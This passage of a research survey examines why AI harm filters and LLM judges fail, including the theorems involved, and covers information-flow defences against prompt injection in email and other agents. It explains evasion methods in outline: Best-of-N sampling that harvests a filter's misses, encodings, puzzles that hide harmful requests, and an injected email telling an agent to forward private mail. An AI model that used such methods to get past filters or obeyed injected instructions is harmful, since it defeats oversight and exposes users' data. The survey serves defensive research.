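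The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. They tested four widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from a Llama model, depending on the attack.

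These results probably make the judges look worse than they are overall, because the researchers labelled only answers that a separate judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The experiment also can't measure the overall catch rate, since nobody looked for harmful answers that that judge had missed. The paper's evidence about missed harm comes from another study, RobustJudge, which evaluated 15 attack techniques and found that some could make judges pass 100% of harmful outputs.

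Attackers can also exploit a judge without meaning to. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variants of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful, so it tends to collect false alarms. In one comparison it seemed the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after correction for false alarms. Someone trying to get harmful text past a filter would collect the filter's misses in the same way, and the filter could catch almost none of those texts.

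Voting among several judges doesn't reliably help. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%.

Human labels depend on a definition of harm too. In this experiment, people labelled an answer harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A certificate based on those labels would bound the probability of attempted compliance, which is not quite the same as the probability of a dangerous answer.

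### Correcting a test for an imperfect judge

If someone can measure a judge's error rates, they can allow for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test of whether a model's true failure rate is below a chosen limit α:

1. People label a small sample of answers, and the judge labels the same ones. This gives estimates of *t* and *f*.
2. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
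3. The software converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged answers, *f* + (*t* − *f*) · α.
4. It lowers this limit to allow for chance variation in both samples.
5. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of the large sample than the lowered limit.

Suppose α is 5%, and people find 30 harmful answers among 1,000. The judge catches 24 of the 30 and wrongly flags 1% of the 970 harmless ones, then labels another 10,000 answers. Step 3 gives a limit of 4.95%, and step 4 lowers it to about 4.1% for a test at the 5% significance level. If the judge had caught only 15 of the 30, the final limit would be about 2.5%. A judge whose catch rate equals its false alarm rate is useless here, because the share it flags doesn't depend on how many answers are harmful.

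The test aims to pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time, though the theorem allows slightly more, by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. A good judge lets the test recognise safe models more often than the human labels could alone, but with a poor judge it is better to use only the human labels. Feng and colleagues also compared their test with prediction-powered inference, an established way of combining a few human labels with many automatic ones. That method usually recognised safe models more often. The advantage of their test is that it shows the judge's error rates, which helps people choose a judge.

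The correction works worst for rare harms, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and estimating the judge's catch rate requires harmful answers. The human labels also have to come from the same distribution as the answers under test. Labelling the results of known attacks would give a catch rate for those attacks, but the judge may do much worse on text produced by a new attack.

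## Theorems on the limits of checking meaning

Judges of harm make mistakes, and several papers offer theorems meant to show that no judge could avoid them. Most of these theorems are correct, but how much they imply for a real filter depends on their premises.

### Syntactic and semantic filters

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2023) describes a filter as a function that returns a permissible text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permissible one, such as "I am unable to answer". A *syntactic* rule defines permissible texts by their patterns, for example by banning any text that contains a slur from a given list. A *semantic* rule defines them by their content, for example by banning any text that explains how to commit a crime. The "walnut" filter enforces a syntactic rule, but the company wanted a semantic one.

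Their first argument against perfect semantic filters has three steps:

1. A model can write programs, and a semantic rule about programs concerns what they do when they run.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.
3. So no filter can apply the rule correctly to everything a model might write.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can correctly check every program for a property that depends only on behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. It builds on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program D always answered this question correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if D's answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it doesn't". D would be wrong about this program,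 so no such D exists.

A filter that could recognise every program that deletes the user's files could also solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation, where it can't affect any files, and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files if and only if M halts, so the filter would determine whether M halts. A similar construction works for other behaviours.

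Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can output any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, because a programmer could correct a finite number of errors with a list and make the filter exact. In that case, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

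### What Rice's theorem implies for prose

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same paper, concludes that deciding whether to censor text because of its meaning is undecidable, so no algorithm can always do it correctly. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes a similarly broad claim about content filters. Both claims are right about a filter for every possible text, since some texts are programs. But Rice's theorem, as *The Two Boundaries* states, applies to programs in a language that can express any computation, so it doesn't show that a filter must fail on riddles about walnuts, which aren't programs.

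Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for a reader who can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this "is not a theorem about persuasion".

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can pick out all the false sentences of arithmetic. So if a model can write any such sentence, no filter can block every false one and let every true one through. A narrower rule can still be checkable. For example, an algorithm can decide the truth of every sentence that uses addition but not multiplication.

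### Answers in code

Real replies have a maximum length, so Glukhov and colleagues offer a second argument that works for short texts. It has three premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible encoding to its answer when a user asks.
2. If a text is impermissible, an encoded version is just as impermissible for a user who can decode it.
3. The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which encodings the user can reverse.

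Moving each letter three places along the alphabet turns "walnut" into "zdoqxw". A less regular encoding could turn the same word into "Nice weather today". For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible encoding turns the first into the second. So a filter that must block every text a user might be able to decode into a forbidden one has to block all text.

The argument depends on treating every possible code as a real one. "Nice weather today" gives away a password only if the user and the model have already agreed that the phrase stands for it. A user who invents the code after reading the reply learns nothing, because they must already know the password to invent it. If the user sets up the code in the prompt, a filter that checks both the prompt and the reply may detect it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this theorem doesn't cover such filters, but point out that a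 prompt can describe the encoding as a complicated program, which brings back the first problem.

The second premise still matters. Whether a text is harmful can depend on what its reader knows, so no fixed list of forbidden texts can fully express the rule.

### What several answers reveal together

A user can combine permissible answers into an impermissible whole, and a filter that checks each answer separately can't detect this. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user must know how to combine the answers and must learn something new from them. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal every secret that can be spelled, because the user learns nothing new from the individual letters.

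In later work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a person learns from a whole conversation. Let *p* be the probability that the person gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*′ · log(*p*′/*p*).

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only 0.02, because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

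A defence meets their standard if expected leakage stays below a limit for the worst choice of questions and the worst starting beliefs in a given collection. If one question leaks at most ε, *k* questions asked in separate conversations leak at most *k*ε, plus a correction for how much the answers depend on each other.

Glukhov and colleagues give an example of such a defence, which returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and a harmless blank otherwise. *t* is set to ε divided by the most that one answer can leak. Suppose an answer can leak up to 2, and the company allows a total of 0.1 over 20 questions. Ignoring the correction, ε is 0.005 and *t* is 0.0025, so the chatbot answers one question in 400. Honest users also get one answer in 400 if the company applies the defence to their questions. Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how useful any defence of this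 kind can be, which is tightest when honest users want much the same information as attackers.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example, an attacker who asks the most revealing question 20 times has about a 5% chance of getting the full answer.

This measure covers paraphrases and riddles because it depends on what the person ends up believing, not on the wording. But someone still has to specify the forbidden answers and estimate what attackers already believe. The experiments use multiple-choice questions, which make both tasks easy.

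### Does every definition of harm leave something out?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that the trouble starts before anyone builds a filter, because no specification can completely capture harm. The claim is

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*),

where *O* is the truth about which cases are harmful and the second *I* is the specification. *H*(*O*), the entropy, measures how uncertain someone is about whether a case is harmful before consulting the specification. *I*(*O*; *I*), the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. If half of all cases are harmful, the entropy is 1 bit. A rule that is right about 90% of the harmful cases and 90% of the harmless ones removes about 0.53 bits.

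Standard information theory already shows that the left side can't exceed the right, and that they are equal when the specification settles every case. Young claims that they are never equal. In a proof sketch, Young argues that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks, whereas a complete specification would lack nothing.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that harm is external. This could mean only that something outside the specification determines what is harmful, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. The result of a coin toss is determined outside the notebook where someone writes it down, yet the notebook can contain the complete result. What people mean by sorting a list is also determined outside any specification, yet two short conditions capture it. If "external" instead means that harm contains information missing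 from the specification, the conclusion follows only because it restates the premise.

Young's argument from ambiguity is better. People use "harm" for injury, distress and financial loss, and they weigh these differently. If a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, people may disagree about which choice does less harm, and then no single specification can match everyone's judgment. But once someone has chosen a meaning, the word's earlier ambiguity doesn't prove that a specification must miss part of that meaning. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a later summary, limits the claim to concepts that are both external and ambiguous.

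Even if the inequality held, the gap could be one case in a trillion. Young proposes using the ratio of the two sides as a safety score, with 1 as the unattainable ideal. But a rule that labels every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would score 1, because it too removes all the uncertainty.

### The finite-rulebook theorem

A rule can be completely specified and still be impossible to check in every case. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads each one and decides whether it may run. One unambiguous rule is that a program must never execute a particular command, "open the safe".

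The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and certifies a program only when there is evidence, of any finite length, that a machine can check in finite time. If programs can express any computation and have unlimited time and memory, no such gatekeeper can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

The proof uses a program that runs another program, M, and opens the safe if M stops. This program is safe exactly when M never stops. With a perfect rulebook, anyone could solve the halting problem by running M while searching for a certificate that the first program is safe, because eventually either M would stop or the search would find a certificate.

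A more concrete example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Certifying this short, readable program under the rulebook would therefore require proving the conjecture.

Two other rules are even harder to check:

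| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, by running the program until it does | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The second rule resembles the ideal for the chatbot with the password, that its replies should not depend on the secret. Some violations are impossible to confirm because, if one report is shorter than the other, the program may have stopped writing the shorter one or may just be slow.

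Pérez-Acle also proves that evidence can confirm exactly those rules about visible behaviour that a finite record can settle, such as "calls the audit program before writing any file", and recommends phrasing requirements this way. Such a rule needs its own linking assumption, since a program can make that call and then do something terrible.

For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a safe program that it fails to certify. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the search would succeed and the program would open the safe. Because the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, no such proof exists, so the search runs forever and the safe stays shut. In tests with four simple checkers, such programs were only about 940 to 950 characters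 longer than the checker. The gatekeeper can add the program to the rulebook, but the enlarged rulebook will fail to certify another safe program.

Programs like this are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one, excluding those whose safety the software couldn't determine.

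### Checkers that refuse some safe cases

None of these theorems rules out a *sound* checker, one that never passes anything forbidden but may refuse some safe cases.

Type checkers for programming languages work this way. Suppose a program sets *x* to the number 3 if *n*² is at least zero and to the word "three" otherwise, and then divides *x* by 2. If *n* is an ordinary whole number, its square is never negative, so the program never tries to divide a word. A typical type checker rejects it anyway, because it doesn't check whether the condition is always true. The programmer has to rewrite one line, but gets a guarantee for every program the checker accepts.

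Pérez-Acle gives the general condition. Let *P* be all the safe programs and *O* the ones the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The theorem shows that *A* cannot equal *P*, but *O* may be much smaller. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, admits only programs it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a machine-checkable proof.

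Designers can also make the programs easier to check. If every loop repeats a fixed number of times, a program always stops, so a checker can run it to find out what it does on a given input. Amer and colleagues add that engineers have verified a particular operating-system kernel even though no procedure can verify every program.

Blocking infinitely many permitted texts need not be a serious problem either, because Amer and colleagues count texts without considering how often they occur. They show that for any distribution of outputs and any small δ, some sound filter blocks a permitted text with probability below δ. It passes the permitted texts in a finite collection that covers nearly all of the probability and blocks everything else. Building this filter, however, requires knowing which texts in the collection are permitted. They also caution that refusals can do harm, for example by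 withholding a warning or a remedy.

English, unlike a programming language, has no rules for proving what a text will do. A sound filter for prose would therefore have to limit the text to approved replies or a very narrow subject.

### Decidable but expensive

If replies have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a table listing the correct verdict for each would be an exact filter. With 50,000 possible tokens and replies of 100 tokens, the table would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. Amer and colleagues point out that a particular filter might still take little computation. But if the rule is undecidable for replies of unlimited length, no single algorithm can produce a correct filter for every maximum length.

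A time limit has a similar effect. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for *T* steps in an isolated sandbox, where it can't do damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finishes well before the limit is wrong about that program.

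*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) models a system that checks whether it has understood its own rules. The model uses ambiguous terms with two readings each and constraints on which readings fit together. Forty such terms have about a trillion combinations of readings. The problem is NP-complete, like verifying ReLU networks, so it is hard in the worst case but not necessarily in typical cases.

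Cryptography gives more direct results about filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, use *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A toy puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 35 each time. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can take a shortcut. They compute (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 24, and then compute 2¹⁶, which also leaves 16 when divided by 35. With a number hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but anyone who doesn't know the factors apparently has to do the squarings one after another.

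Their theorem about prompts starts from any program that writes varied, harmless prompts by making random choices. An attacker replaces the random choices with a puzzle that looks random and hides a harmful request, so the prompts still read like harmless ones. A specially built model recovers the choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter with much less computing time can't detect the puzzle.

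This result rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, and so do one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally expect both to be true, but neither assumption is proved. A quantum computer could break the version based on squaring, though newer versions may resist one.
- The filter is much weaker than the model. The theorem doesn't cover a filter of equal strength, but Ball and colleagues argue that today's filters are usually far smaller than the models they guard.
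- The model is built to solve such puzzles. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work for every model. This is a fair demand if a regulator can't inspect the model, but less so if a company is filtering its own.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), also covers stronger filters. One-way functions are enough to defeat every efficient filter if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and public-key encryption is enough if the model publishes a key that attackers can use. Both results require a model set up to help attackers. The earlier version also raises the question of who would check a filter as capable as the model. This difficulty is much like the one in Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4, where an ideal distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

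The theorem about outputs covers efficient filters with more computing time than the model, but Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the definition of harm. A reply counts as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution, and the puzzle takes longer to solve than any efficient filter can run. They compare this to harm that shows only in the long run, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. So the theorem shows that filtering can be infeasible when determining whether a reply is harmful takes too much computation. Many harms are much easier to recognise. For example, anyone who knows German can see at once that "Walnuss" gives away the password.

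## Guarantees about actions and their effects

Text does nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Designers can therefore restrict what a text can cause without judging what it means.

Guarantees about actions matter most for agents, which can send emails, move money or run programs. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A filter would have to recognise every such instruction, however it was worded. *Information-flow control*, a much older idea from computer security, instead tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

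### An email assistant that tracks its sources

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one listing the people who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people on every list may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

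Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outside address. FIDES can handle the request in three steps:

1. A language model called the planner, which has seen only the user's request, asks to read the emails. The surrounding program stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
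2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. The program stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planner asks the program to send the summary to the manager. The program first checks that the decision to send and the address both came from trusted data, and that the manager may read everything in the summary.

The attacker's email can't change the address or add a second message, whatever its wording, language or code, because nothing in it reaches the planner. The planner can inspect a variable, but its later actions count as untrusted, and the program blocks any that are sensitive.

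Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which means that if the same fixed sequence of tool calls runs on two sets of data that differ only in their private parts, the public parts are still the same afterwards. The calls therefore can't copy private data to a public place, but the choice of calls can still reveal private information. For example, if an assistant sends a supplier a standard letter only when a private budget has been approved, the supplier learns of the approval when the letter arrives.

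The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the second model to write an empty summary. The email could also make the model describe a late project as on schedule, and that summary would pass every check and the program would send it to the manager. A stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of an outside email.

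In some tasks, the agent's next action depends on an email's content. For example, the agent may have to add a calendar event if someone has asked for a meeting. For such tasks, FIDES can let the second model pass the planner a single yes or no. An attacker can falsify the answer, but one bit is too small to hold a new instruction.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. The table gives results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

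| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. Some of the remaining loss came from the planner's mistakes. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other losses follow from the policy, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

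The zero counts of successful attacks slightly overstate the protection. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were based on knowing where attacks would come from. They also inspected and removed three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes against FIDES with checks. The cases they removed across all systems included attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions, which is the same gap as in the misleading summary.

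### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, can extract a name or a date from an email, but its output can only fill in a variable in that program. At each tool call, CaMeL checks where the data came from and who may read it.

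Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. This lets them enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. They can also require that something eventually happens, such as closing every open incident ticket. They assume that a loop may repeat any number of times, so the check can reject safe programs.

An agent can follow a correct plan and still use the wrong data. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the agent can pay the attacker even though the invoice contains no hidden instruction. SPA therefore keeps the labels on stored data and stops untrusted data from determining sensitive actions.

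No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SPA, but these checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version of the benchmark with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to plans that pass outside data to sensitive actions, as many legitimate tasks require. To pay an invoice, for instance, the agent needs the account number on it, and the label doesn't show whether that number is genuine.

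Guarantees for single agents also don't automatically extend to groups, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. When one agent gives another a task, the second treats the first as its user, so text from an outside source can arrive as a trusted instruction. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. Sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel reduced the success rate to 0.0%. The agents also completed fewer tasks with this channel, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

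### Comparison with an agent that ignores the attacker

Ideally, the replies of the chatbot with the password "walnut" would not depend on the password. Computer scientists call this property *noninterference*. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that sends the user's calendar to people who request a meeting reveals private data on purpose.

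Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same thing but sees different results because the private data differ. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such pair, some input from the attacker would make the reference agent reveal the same difference. An agent can still be relatively secure if an injected instruction makes it send the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would make the reference agent send it too. But it is not relatively secure if an injected instruction makes it send a password-reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

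Dongol's main theorem, which has been machine-checked, states that an agent is relatively secure if first reading untrusted text permanently removes its access to every tool an attacker could exploit. This holds however the text is worded. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

The definition sometimes accepts what most people would call a leak. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret code is right. For any two codes, some guess distinguishes them, so an agent still counts as relatively secure even if an attacker tricks it into sending the whole code. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by not letting the reference agent's input depend on the secret. An agent that can't do anything passes both versions.

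The theorems also assume that every tool call goes through the restrictions and that sources labeled trusted are trustworthy. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders violates the second assumption. Even showing the user a reply can violate the first, if the reply loads an image from the attacker's server.

### World models and a drone near a forbidden zone

Information-flow control restricts where data can go, but *guaranteed safe AI* aims for guarantees about what then happens in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of the co-authors, Nora Ammann, summarises the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It has three parts:

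- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each output the AI might produce.
- A *safety specification* states which conditions of the world are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model, sometimes with a bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose a drone must stay out of a zone around an airport. It is flying straight towards the boundary at 8 metres per second, and its sensor shows a distance of 30 metres. Once a second, an AI proposes how to change the speed. The world model makes three claims:

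- Braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second each second.
- Wind can raise or lower the speed by up to 1 metre per second each second.
- The distance reading is accurate to within 2 metres.

The specification requires the drone's distance to the zone to stay above zero. The verifier accepts a command only if, after carrying it out, the drone could still stop before reaching the zone, even in the worst case.

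Suppose the AI proposes to speed up by 2 metres per second over the next second. With the worst wind, the drone travels 9.5 metres in that second and reaches 11 metres per second. Braking against the wind then takes 11²/(2 × 4), or about 15.1 metres. The drone therefore needs 24.6 metres in total, and the true distance is at least 28, so the verifier accepts. If the reading were 26 metres, the true distance might be only 24, so the verifier would refuse and a simple backup controller would brake.

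If the drone can stop in time at the start, it never enters the zone, because every accepted command leaves it able to stop in time and the backup controller stops it after a refusal. Ammann describes a similar arrangement, whose advantage is that the verifier only has to check a short time ahead.

The verifier checks only the AI's commands, so the proof holds however the AI chooses them, even if the AI is too large to verify or an attacker has persuaded it to fly at the airport. This guarantee also covers the aircraft's movement, whereas the ACAS Xu properties concern single pieces of advice.

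The world model's limits must include every wind that occurs, but the model doesn't have to predict the wind. Ammann calls this *sound over-approximation*. Its drawback is unnecessary caution. On a calm day with a perfect sensor, the drone would need only 19 metres, but the verifier would still refuse the command at 26 metres.

If the wind exceeds the limit, the theorem is still true but the drone may enter the zone. With gusts that add 3 metres per second each second, it would need about 53 metres to stop after the accepted command. To handle such errors, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares events with the world model and switches to the backup when they disagree. If the monitor reacted at once, the drone would stop within 16 metres.

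### Harmful DNA and other things that are hard to model

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that provable compliance with human requirements is the only path to controllable AI of general human ability. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order but can't make anything dangerous.

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes, replies that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He thinks predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

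Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a proof. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. This property would be much easier to prove, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmful. Research on new sequences would also have to wait for the board's approval.

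Ammann proposes judging new sequences without simulating a body. A program would compare each protein of a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus couldn't infect anyone. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, since they also enter cells. It covers only infection of people, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass. Ammann accepts that the check is too hard for now.

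Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the framework as a whole, saying that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would prefer researchers to study the threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so other people can inspect them.

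The move helps a great deal with the drone, because engineers can measure the brakes and set a cautious limit for wind. It helps much less with an unknown virus, because nobody yet has limits that are both trustworthy and loose enough to allow useful medicine. Ammann largely agrees about where the approach applies. He recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids, but thinks a formal specification of safety is probably out of reach for chatbots.

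That concession is part of what frustrates Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on the post, he complains that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but talk about near-future AI in general when they argue for the programme's importance. He also thinks that planning for monitors makes no sense for someone who believes they have a guarantee. This seems fair as a complaint about the word "guaranteed", but if a proof assumes that the wind stays below a certain speed, there is good reason to measure the wind.

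Omohundro begins his case for the programme by arguing that a complex system without a proof probably has flaws, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit them.

### What the programme had delivered by late 2026

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could show progress, including a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would manage it. He wins if there is no verified design, or fewer than three working copies, by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The supporter later put their chances of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

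Guarantees have been more successful for software, where the "world" is mostly the programming language, whose rules people wrote. In a November talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems could write programs together with proofs that the programs met their specifications 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was also working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. These success rates fit Dickson's expectation that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Dickson also points out that the verified software on Perseverance came with no proof that its Mars landing would succeed.

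The field still treats most of this as work to be done. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists and officials ranked the most important projects in AI security, placing permission systems for agents third and formal verification of security properties ninth.

### Assumptions about the world instead of wording

These guarantees depend on a description of the world and a list of forbidden effects, either of which can be wrong. They do not require a complete list of phrases or a judge that can recognise a riddle.

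| System | What holds for any wording | What must be true of the world | A harm the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Untrusted text can't choose who receives a message | The labels are right and every tool call goes through the checks | A false summary |
| Drone | The drone stays out of the zone | Wind, brakes and sensor stay within their limits | A crash outside the zone |
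| DNA machine | The machine makes only approved sequences | Nobody can tamper with the machine | An approved sequence that turns out to be dangerous |

Ordinary engineering methods can test most of the assumptions in the third column. The false summary is harder to add to the list because it does harm by misleading the manager. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

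Ammann's proposal for limiting hidden messages may help a little here. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. Another commenter suggested that people might be safe from manipulation below a certain total number of bits, but added that nobody knows a good value for that limit. Ammann's proposal would not work for the email assistant, because a summary can be correct in many different wordings.
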